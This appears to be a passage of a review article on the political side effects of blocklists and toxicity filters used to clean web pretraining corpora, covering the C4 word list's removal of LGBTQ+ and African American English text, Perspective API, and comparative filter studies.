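# Political side effects of blocklists and toxicity filters on web corpora

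## How harmful text is filtered out of web corpora

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the text in a web corpus, a huge collection of text scraped from web pages. The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new version every month with 200 to 300 terabytes of text. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) describe the archive as non-curated and found hate speech and sexually explicit pages in it, even after filtering.

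Developers run the archive through a series of automatic filters before training on it. Many of these filters only remove junk such as menus, error messages and duplicates. Harm filters remove text that counts, under some rule, as offensive, hateful, sexual or dangerous. Researchers report that harm filters also delete harmless writing by and about minorities, and conservatives say that these filters suppress conservative speech.

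### One page's way to the training set

Suppose a clinic publishes a page in plain English that tells gay men where to get an HIV test and how to have safer sex. A crawler copies the page, and an extraction program strips out the markup. Developers run the filtering steps that follow in different orders, and few use all of them. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese model family, describes a pipeline that uses nearly all of them. It removes duplicates, then filters the text with blocked domains, blocked words, a pornography classifier and a toxicity classifier, and finally filters for quality.

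Language detection estimates the probability that a text is English. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, required a probability of at least 0.99 when they made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. C4 is about 750 gigabytes of text filtered from the April 2019 crawl. The Allen Institute for AI used a threshold of 0.65 for its open model Olmo 3, whose technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives document counts for nearly every step. The clinic's page should pass either threshold.

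Deduplication keeps one copy of any text that repeats in the collection, so if forty sites reprinted a clinic's advice, one copy stays. The Olmo team used it to go from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

A word blocklist checks a page's text and either keeps or removes the page. The list used for C4 contains the word "sex", so that pipeline removes the clinic's page at this step. A blocklist of web addresses checks only the address. The Olmo team deletes a document if its address contains a banned word or a banned fragment of a word.

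A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. It gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes texts that score above a chosen threshold.

The last step is a quality filter, which scores text by how closely it resembles writing that the developers chose as good examples. For Olmo 3, the good examples came from instruction data, chatbot conversations and a collection of explanations for lay readers, while the bad examples came from general web text. Olmo 3's developers also sorted pages into 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Adult Content", and split each topic into 20 quality bands. They then drew unequal amounts from the resulting 480 bins, so a page that was never deleted can still have little chance of being used in training.

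In the Olmo counts, the URL blocklist for spam and adult sites removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or 0.9%, while rules about length removed 103.4 billion, or about 40%. Because the blocklist removes such a small share, any political effect it has must come mainly from which pages it removes.

### Two rules for deleting a page

Nearly all harm filters use one of two rules. The blocklist rule deletes a document if it contains any word on a list, regardless of how often the word occurs, what it means in context or how long the document is.

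A filter that removes every page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long pages than short ones. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words fall at random, a 500-word page has about a 95% chance of being kept (0.9999^500), and a 10,000-word page has about a 37% chance. Real words cluster by subject, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a long court judgment or medical guide is more likely to be removed than a short post with the same vocabulary.

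A classifier filter deletes a document if its score s(d) exceeds a threshold t, and the choice of t varies widely. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) labels a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. *DataComp* (2023), which describes a collection of images and captions, used a threshold of 0.1 and discarded a sample if any one of seven scores (for insults, threats, sexual content and so on) exceeded it. Some sexual captions still got through, but lowering the threshold further sharply increased the number of harmless texts removed (false positives).

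A developer can also set the threshold as a quota. *Apertus* (2025), which describes the Swiss open model of the same name, scored web documents in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each. A quota removes the same share of text in every language regardless of how much abuse it contains, so in languages with little abuse, the filter also removes milder text to reach 5%.

### The word list from an image library

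The C4 team took its blocklist from Shutterstock, a stock-image company that had written it to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In its description of the list, titled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock asked what it "wouldn't … want to suggest that people look at", called the answer subjective and invited the public to add to the list.

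That test is sensible for autocompletion, where a user who isn't shown a suggestion can still find the picture by typing a few more letters. C4's filter deletes the whole page when it fails the same test, so the model is never trained on it.

In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators in July 2022 about why the team used the blocklist. Nine engineers worked on the language model that needed the data, and none was "the dataset person". They did not want to impose their own idea of good web content, and Google would not let them publish an exclusion list of their own. Using a ready-made list of over 400 words moved the responsibility to somebody else. The creator called it "the best bad option" and said the loss of text by and about marginalised people was somewhat expected but not intended. This is one person's memory, three years after the event, but it suggests that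 C4 took on the political judgements in somebody else's list because the team wanted to avoid making its own.

### How Perspective API turns ratings into a score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) names Google and DeepMind among the companies that have used it to filter pretraining text.

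To build its toxicity score, Jigsaw gathered comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites and had between three and ten crowdworkers rate each one. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that a comment's label is the share of raters who call it toxic, so if six out of ten do, the label is 0.6. Jigsaw then trains a model to predict the label from the text alone, which lets it score any new text without a human rater. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which one model processes text in many languages character by character.

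Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets a score of 0.8 as indicating that about 80% of users would find the text toxic, and Gehman and colleagues also treat the score as a probability. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus.

Suppose a score of 0.8 is the right probability of toxicity in a collection where half the texts are toxic, which makes the odds four to one. In a collection where one text in a hundred is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%, so nearly all the texts with that score would be harmless. A score that is a fair probability on the comments Jigsaw used for calibration can therefore be a poor one on a web crawl.

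Jigsaw's service scored only the first 501 characters of its input, so a developer who submitted a whole web page received a score for only its opening lines. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers, so a threshold of 0.5 could filter out different texts from one year to the next. When other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, about 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

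Jigsaw's Perspective service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, see the main consequence as the loss of any way to check old results by scoring the texts again. They have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions to raters. They also want researchers to own and govern any successor. Their paper is a position paper, and they concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

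Perspective's judgements persist in other classifiers despite the closure. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining data, describes a classifier trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples with the stated aim of matching Perspective. The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. If raters in the original panels misjudged some kind of speech, classifiers like these will probably repeat the mistake.

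### Who uses which filter

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models, gathered mainly from public leaderboards, and sorts their filtering methods into eight types.

| Type | How it works | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source | Take text only from trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet |
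| Document seeding | Pick pages by a sign of approval, such as upvoted links on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Keep text that resembles a chosen reference | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Delete text with a high harm score | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
| Rule-based | Delete text by word list or other fixed rule | T5 (C4), Falcon, Gemma |
| Web-address blocklist | Delete everything from listed sites | Falcon |
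| Human-in-the-loop | Involve people in choosing or checking data | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Follow the developer's own policy on harmful text | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, Llama 3 |

The methods in the first three rows are not designed to remove harmful text, although a developer may hope that good sources contain less of it. Ten other entries, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no harm filter, but this is not evidence that their developers used none.

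Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that disclosure has declined. The earliest models in their survey had no harm filters to describe. A later group, with C4 as the main example, published both the method and the data. Most recent reports describe their filters in only a sentence or two. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but does not publish the filters. Outsiders cannot measure what such a filter deleted, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence on side effects concerns C4, a corpus from 2019.

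Open projects still publish their methods, and their recent choices differ. The Allen Institute used classifiers trained on Jigsaw comments to find hateful and sexual text in its earlier corpus, documented in *Dolma* (2024). *Olmo 3* lists no toxicity classifier in its web pipeline. Apart from the address blocklist, any other filtering of abusive text from that corpus is a side effect of the quality filter and the topic weights.

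The Apertus team trained its toxicity classifiers on texts rated for five kinds of harm, including racial, religious and gender bias, and counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of them. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version applies the same filters. In the first version, however, the team exempted some sources, including an educational subset of the web called DCLM-Edu, reasoning that selection for educational value had already filtered it. DCLM-Edu supplies 47.5% of the text in the first two training stages of Apertus 1.5. If the exemption still holds, the team did not run the toxicity classifier on almost half of that text. The reasoning behind the exemption is also open to doubt, because two quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested let most of the harmful sentences through.

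### What counts as a political side effect

A harm filter has a political side effect when removing harmful text also changes the amount of text by, about or in favour of a politically contested group. One way to measure this is the removal rate, the share of a group's documents that the filter deletes. If the removal rate is g for the group and r for the whole corpus, the group's share of the corpus is multiplied by (1 − g)/(1 − r). For example, if a group has 2% of all documents and the filter deletes 30% of the group's documents and 10% of the whole corpus, the group's share falls to about 1.6%.

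Under this definition, a filter can have a political side effect even if it makes no mistakes. If one party's supporters post more slurs than their opponents, a filter that deletes only slurs will shrink that party's share of the corpus. Whether anyone should object to this effect is a separate question.

Text by a group, text about it and text in favour of it need to be measured separately. The clinic's page is about gay men, but a straight nurse may have written it, and it doesn't argue for anything. A recipe in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, is written by members of a group, but its subject isn't political. A sermon against same-sex marriage is about gay people and opposes something many of them want, so deleting it reduces the amount of text about them but raises the share of text that takes their side.

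Topic is the easiest of these to measure, because a researcher can search for words. Measuring support for a position requires a human reader or a classifier that imitates one. Authorship is the hardest to measure, since web pages seldom carry reliable information about who wrote them, so researchers usually use dialect as a clue. Topic and authorship are easy to confuse. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the C4 word list disproportionately removed documents "in dialects of English associated with minority identities", and gave text in African American English and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities as examples. Only the first example concerns a dialect. Anyone can write text that discusses LGBTQ+ identities, including people hostile to those identities.

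## What the C4 word list removed

To find out what a filter deleted, a researcher needs a copy of the corpus made without that filter, and developers rarely publish one. But Google published the scripts that build C4, so anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing could rerun them without the word list. Dodge and colleagues did this for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and put the results online. Their audit is still the best-documented case of a harm filter's side effects.

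The corpus comes in three versions. The least filtered contains the 1.1 billion documents from the April 2019 crawl that a program identified as English. The second applies every C4 filter except the word list and has 395 million documents. The third is C4 itself, which also applies the word list and has 365 million. The word list therefore removed any document that is in the second version but not in C4.

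Rules unrelated to offence account for most of the reduction from the raw crawl. The C4 team dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates programming code. The word list was one more filter in this series. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* mentions offensive language alongside placeholder text and source code, as material unlikely to help with the tasks the team had in mind. The earlier rules may also have affected some groups more than others, but a comparison of the last two versions can't detect this, because both had already passed those rules.

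### Why the list removed so much text

The list removed 30 million documents, or 7.6%, but 21% of the tokens, the words and punctuation marks into which a program splits text. This reduced the corpus from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining ones.

The bias of any-match rules against long pages, described in the previous section, would produce a gap like this. If a share p of words are on the list, a document of n words has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of being removed. With p = 1/10,000, that is about 4% at 400 words and 18% at 2,000. Removing a long document also removes more words. If nine pages have 300 words each and a tenth has 3,000, the filter with the same p removes on average 5.3% of the pages and 15% of the words. The ratio between those two figures is close to the ratio between the two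 losses in C4.

C4 has many short pages and a few long ones. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten training corpora, gives a median length of 227 tokens for C4, roughly half the average.

Length may not be the whole explanation, because long documents also score worse on other measures. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that among the documents that remained in C4 after the word list was applied, highly toxic ones are about 2.5 times as long as others. Some of the long pages that the list removed must have contained much more than one stray word.

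A page's vocabulary also affects its chance of removal. On a page of safer-sex advice, one word in 500 might easily be on the list. At that rate, a 400-word page has a 55% chance of removal, compared with 4% for a page of the same length on an average subject.

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues drew a random sample of 100,000 removed documents. They represented each document by the words that were frequent in it and rare elsewhere, then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group similar documents into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual and held 31% of the documents. Others concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

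The other 69% of removals weren't all mistakes. Some clusters consisted of hate speech, which the filter was supposed to remove, and a cluster labeled as gaming can include pages full of slurs, because the label describes only the typical document. Still, pornography is the obvious target for a list like this, and it seems to have made up well under half of what the filter deleted.

The next step was to see which identities the removed text mentioned. The team wrote 22 search patterns for words such as "gay", "trans", "Muslim", "Christian", "white" and "women". For each pattern they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a mention m and removal r:

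PMI(m, r) = log [ P(m and r) / (P(m) × P(r)) ]

If mentions had no connection with removal, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. The fraction also equals the removal rate of documents that mention the identity divided by the removal rate of the whole corpus, or P(r given m) / P(r). Since the overall rate was 7.6%, a PMI of 1 (using natural logarithms) would mean the list removed about 21% of the documents that mention the identity.

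Words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") scored highest, above racial and ethnic terms. The presence of "heterosexual" in this group suggests that the list filters text about sexuality in general. But people seldom write about orientation without mentioning gay, lesbian or bisexual people, so most of the removed text about orientation probably concerns them.

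The absolute scores are hard to interpret because of document length. A long page is more likely to contain both a listed word and any given identity word, so the two tend to appear together even when they are unrelated. In the ten-page example above, a harmless word that turned up at random once in 10,000 words would have a PMI of about 1.0. The scores for race are also less informative because searches for "white" and "black" find paint and dresses as well as people. Document length does not easily explain the high rank of "gay" and "lesbian", because it raises the scores of all 22 patterns.

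*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for transgender people. The study took sentences from a 2024 crawl that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender (non-transgender) people. These percentages show how often the C4 list was among the filters that flagged a sentence. They are not removal rates, because the calculation leaves out sentences that no filter flagged.

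### How many removals were mistakes

A high removal rate could mean that a group's name appears on many pornographic pages. To check, Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled removals for each word were therefore not clear errors, probably because pornographic sites use both words as category labels.

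People who cite the audit often omit this result, which weakens the simplest version of the complaint, that the list mostly deleted innocent pages about gay people. But the sample was very small. Even if the team read 50 documents for each word, which is unclear from the paper, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

What counts as an error is also debatable. The category "sexual" is broader than "harmful" and includes the clinic's page on safer sex. Stranisci and colleagues instead asked two linguistics students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, and then say whether they would remove it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. This figure covers four filters, including the C4 list, and the researchers deliberately favoured sentences on which automatic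 systems disagreed. The students also judged single sentences, whereas Dodge's team judged documents. Nearly 90% is therefore too high an estimate of the C4 list's error rate, but the contrast with 22% and 36% shows how much the result depends on the question readers are asked.

The list removed harmless pages, including legislative discussions of same-sex marriage and scientific and medical text. If the filter treats a hyphen as a break between words, the phrase "same-sex marriage" is enough to delete a page, whichever side the page takes. A page that uses only "marriage equality" or "traditional marriage" would stay. How much text each side lost would then depend on how often it used the deleted phrase. Dodge and colleagues did not sort the removed pages by position, so their audit gives good evidence that the list affected a political topic, but no evidence about whether it changed the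 corpus's political lean.

### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues examined how the filter affected different dialects. They considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who had written each page, so they classified the language instead. They used a model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates the probability that a text is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or an "other" category, which its makers intended for Asian-aligned English. The team gave each document the most probable label.

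The table shows the removal rate for each label. The third column applies the formula (1 − g)/(1 − r) from the previous section, with r = 7.6%, to show how the list changed each group's share of the corpus.

| Dialect label | Removal rate | Share of corpus multiplied by | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.63 | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.74 | 0.09% |
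| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1.02 | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | 1.00 | about 2% |

Weighting these rates by group size gives an overall loss of about 6.3%, compared with 7.6% from the document counts. The discrepancy changes the multipliers by no more than 0.02.

The list removed documents labelled African American English (AAE) at nearly seven times the rate of documents labelled White-aligned. Some of the difference must come from reclaimed words. The list includes a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves, and Dodge and colleagues cite research finding that people take less offence at it from a Black speaker than from a white one. The filter checks only whether a listed word appears, so it removes the document whoever is speaking.

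In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same dialect model. They found 447,032 AAE documents in the version without the word list and 280,604 in C4. This 37% loss is reasonably close to the earlier 42%.

In their counts, AAE was already very scarce before the list was applied, at about one document in 880, and it fell to about one in 1,300 afterward. Deas and colleagues found far less of it in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that keeps only highly educational pages, where about one document in 113,000 was labeled AAE. Filtering for quality can evidently remove much more of a dialect than a list of banned words does.

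### Whether the labelled documents were really AAE

A model trained on tweets may misclassify web pages, so Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics to read 1,054 documents that the model had selected. The readers often disagreed with the model's classifications, and they disagreed most where its confidence scores were highest.

| Model's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found AAE features |
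|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which the model had evidently learned to associate with Black neighbourhoods. Another was a passage in Hawaiian Creole. About 42% of the documents contained identifiable AAE when the bands are weighted by size. But the bands contain only about 60,000 documents in total. At least 220,000 of the 280,604 documents labelled AAE in C4 got that label only because it was the most likely of four, with a probability below 0.5, and the readers judged none of these.

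The removal rate of 42% therefore covers a mixture of real AAE, rap lyrics, pages about music and keyword spam. The readers found AAE in a larger share of the removed documents than of the surviving ones, which suggests that the rate for real AAE was higher than the rate for the whole mixture. If, for illustration, half of the removed documents and a third of the survivors were real AAE, the list would have removed 47% of the real AAE, more than the 37% that the raw counts give.

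A grammar check supports the same conclusion. Deas and colleagues ran a second program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions of AAE, such as the "be" in "He be driving" and the missing verb in "He at home". All 17 were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the list. The missing verb was the most common construction in the unfiltered version but ranked much lower in C4, so the list also changed which kinds of AAE were left. A word list can't search for a missing verb, so the filter must have removed these sentences because of other words on the same pages.

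The AAE that remained was often a poor example of the dialect. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and the rest included posts from corporate social media accounts imitating Black speech to sell things. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before the word list was applied.

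The readers also judged 28.9% of the surviving AAE texts inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% stereotypical or harmful in how they portrayed AAE speakers. These two figures deserve much less weight than the others. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the readers reached 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotyping, and the researchers could measure this on only about 14 shared texts. They had deliberately left both terms undefined because they wanted the readers' own views.

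The unfiltered version received more of both judgements, so the list removed some of what it was supposed to. Much of what it missed contained listed words written with asterisks or altered spellings, which exact matching doesn't catch.

### The case for and against the list

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. They argue that text can be hateful without containing a listed word, for instance through innuendo, and that whether a listed word is offensive depends on who says it and where. They expect models trained on the filtered text to work less well for the people whose text is missing, but they did not train a model to test this. They offer no replacement filter and admit that even human readers would have trouble agreeing on what to remove.

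A developer could defend the list as thorough at its narrow job of removing offensive language. *What's In My Big Data?* searched ten corpora for possibly offensive words, using a different list. It found them in 0.01% of C4's documents, against 7.7% to 13.8% in four comparable corpora (The Pile, RedPajama, OSCAR and OpenWebText). Offensive words that do not refer to a minority appeared 47 times in all of C4 and millions of times in each of the other four.

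The removal also changed the vocabulary of T5, the model for which Google made C4. Google derived T5's set of word fragments from the filtered text, so T5 represents "sex" as two fragments, "s" and "ex".

It is less clear that the list made C4 much less abusive. Checking one word list with another is bound to make the first look effective. A toxicity classifier used in the same study flagged 5.75% of C4's documents, against 8.3% to 16.5% in the four other corpora, which is a real difference but far smaller than the one the word-list check found. Some of it may come from C4's short documents, because the study counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any sentence in it. C4 also still contained 158,000 possibly offensive terms for minorities, so the list was much better at removing ordinary swearing than slurs.

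The same data show that harmless words for minority groups remain common in C4 despite the list. They occur about 950 times per million tokens, compared with about 830 in The Pile and 1,150 in OSCAR. The comparison is rough because these corpora differ in many other ways, but it fits the finding that, among identity terms, the list most affected those for sexual orientation.

Cost is the other usual argument for word lists. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* grants that they are convenient and easy to run on trillions of tokens, but calls them fundamentally problematic because toxicity depends on context. It recommends replacing the outdated C4 list with a newer one called ToxicTrig. The saving from using a word list may be small. *What's In My Big Data?* estimated that searching all of C4 for listed words cost about $31 in computing time, and that running a simple toxicity classifier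 over it cost about the same. A large neural network would cost far more, but a developer who can afford to train a language model can afford a basic classifier.

The better argument for the list is that it is public and its rule is simple, so anyone can check why a page is missing from C4. An unpublished classifier may well delete fewer harmless pages, but outsiders could not check why it removed a page.

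## Comparing several filters on the same text

The audits of C4 tested only one word list, so the side effects they found could be specific to that list. Several research groups have since run different filters over the same text, so their results can show which effects recur.

### Seven filters on one crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed filtering methods and also tested seven filters on text from the August 2024 Common Crawl. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each and used software to find people's names. They then looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. On average, a sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify.

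Two of the filters are word lists: the Shutterstock list used for C4, and a shortened version of Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms. Three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, the classifier from Dolma, and profanity-check, which another team had used on The Pile. The last two are quality filters, one based on Wikipedia and one on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

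| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
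| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Of the five harm filters, the Shutterstock list removed the most, and in practice it would remove more than the table shows, because the researchers removed only the sentence that contained a listed word, whereas C4's pipeline deleted the whole page. Perspective's removal rates are tiny partly because the threshold was high, at 0.8. At 0.5, the cutoff in *RealToxicityPrompts*, it would have removed more, and the gaps between groups might have been different.

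### What each filter catches

The two word lists target different content. The Shutterstock list's five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Since every sentence in the test names a person, some matches for "dick" are probably the name, as in Dick Cheney. If so, the list's removal rate for men overstates the sexual content in sentences about them, and the true gap between women and men is wider than the table shows.

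The most frequent Hatebase matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". These terms can appear in hate speech, but "slave" and "blacks" are also common in writing about history, including histories of Black Americans, and biographies often introduce a woman as "married to" someone. This may be why the list removed text about post-colonial women most often, although Stranisci and Hardmeier did not break down the matches by group.

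The classifiers also disagreed. Dolma's flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective only 459. The other two caught most of what Perspective flagged, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences Dolma's classifier did. Those two shared about 950 sentences, roughly a quarter of all those either one flagged. The Dolma team trained its classifier on Jigsaw's comments, so a developer might expect it to agree more with other toxicity classifiers.

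*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread on queer slang. The researchers ran four classifiers on 790 sentences, half of which human readers had judged harmful. At the settings used, Dolma's classifier caught 29% of the harmful sentences, while a version of HateBERT, the most sensitive of the four, caught 80%. The published precision figures imply that HateBERT also flagged about 31% of the harmless sentences, compared with about 6% for Dolma's classifier.

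The quality filters did little to remove harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, which increased the flagged share of the corpus by about a quarter. Some of the flagged sentences were surely harmless, since the harm filter flags even a well-written biography if it contains "married to".

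Newer safety models use even broader definitions of harm. Stranisci and colleagues compared four harm filters with three guardrails, which are models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. They gave the guardrails 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. Of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, 68.6% fell under intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of the sentences it flagged as unsafe.

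One sentence in the collection accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. All four filters passed it, but all three guardrails flagged it. Filtering a corpus with such a guardrail would delete political claims that the older word lists and classifiers keep.

### Whether harm filters remove women

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented. In the table's ten comparisons between women and men of the same origin under a harm filter, women had the higher removal rate in nine and tied with men in the other. There is no such pattern for origin. The Shutterstock list removed Western people more often than post-colonial people of the same gender, while Hatebase did the reverse.

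Most of the gaps are very small, however. Under Perspective, the difference between Western women and Western men is about four mentions in a sample of 128,000. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate for Western men, but the higher rate was still below 1%. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions in the unfiltered samples, and at the removal rates in the table, the Shutterstock list would lower that share to 21.2%.

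The quality filters have a larger effect in the opposite direction. By the same calculation, the OpenWebText filter would raise women's share to 24.7%, about ten times the change the Shutterstock list would cause. A corpus that passed through both filters would therefore mention women proportionally more often than the raw crawl does.

The harm filters also removed women who were not typical of those in the samples. Among Western women, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation in removed sentences, though it was not among their five most common occupations overall. For men, the occupations in removed sentences closely matched those in the full samples. If the Shutterstock list had removed Western women at the men's rate, it would have deleted about 420 fewer mentions per sample. Pornographic performers could account for much of that difference, but Stranisci and Hardmeier do not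 report removal rates that exclude them. They accept that removing some of this material is not necessarily bad.

People also disagree about whether deleting sexual text harms the women in it. The two students who judged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues marked 41 for removal because the sentences presented sex workers as commodities, and 22 to be kept because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services.

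Counting named people has limits because Wikidata contains more men than women and more Westerners than others, and mostly covers people with some public record. The clinic's page on HIV tests names nobody, so this benchmark would not have included it. The follow-up study by Stranisci and colleagues partly fixes this by also searching for words that refer to gender. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. For Dolma's classifier, the figures were 25.5% and 23.5%. The gap under the C4 list is therefore not confined to famous people, but the follow-up did not separate pornography from other text either.

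### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues, who had counted AAE in C4, also tested 16 automatic filters on RedPajama-v2, a large collection of lightly filtered web text. They used the same dialect model as before to pick more than 200,000 documents, half with at least an 80% probability of being AAE and half with at least an 80% probability of being White-aligned English. Because the filters score text on different scales, they subtracted each filter's mean score and divided by its standard deviation. They also reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a better chance of being kept.

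Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents a lower average score. These included the toxicity classifier from Dolma and a language detector, which evidently assigned the AAE documents a lower probability of being in English. The other 14 filters were all quality filters, so the result is broad evidence about quality filtering but adds only one classifier to the evidence from C4 about harm filtering.

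The test also does not measure removal rates. Two groups can have different average scores and still lose similar shares of text if the filter deletes only the few per cent of documents with the lowest scores. With so many documents, even a small difference in averages is statistically significant.

The dialect labels may also be unreliable. In C4, native speakers found features of AAE in fewer than a third of the documents that the model gave a probability above 0.8. If the RedPajama sample is similar, the low scores of many of its "AAE" documents are weak evidence of how a filter treats Black speakers.

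A second experiment avoided this problem by using text from known sources: transcribed conversations with AAE speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above both lyrics and tweets, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. So the filters seem to respond to slang, spelling and profanity as well as to grammar. The experiment had no matching set of conversations, songs and tweets in White-aligned English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of the kind of text.

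Deas and colleagues point out that transcribed conversations are rare on the web. A crawler is therefore least likely to find the AAE that filters score highest, and changing the filter alone would not bring much of it into a corpus.

Two of the three filters that did not give African American English (AAE) lower scores were classifiers trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia. This is surprising, because Wikipedia contains almost no AAE. Using Wikipedia as a model of good writing does not explain the result on its own, since other filters in the test also did this and still gave AAE lower scores.

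### Filters and the people who write web pages

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. They extracted each site's topic and country, and for personal sites also roles such as "teacher", "mother" or "Christian". They then ran six quality filters and four language detectors, but no harm filters, on one other page from each site.

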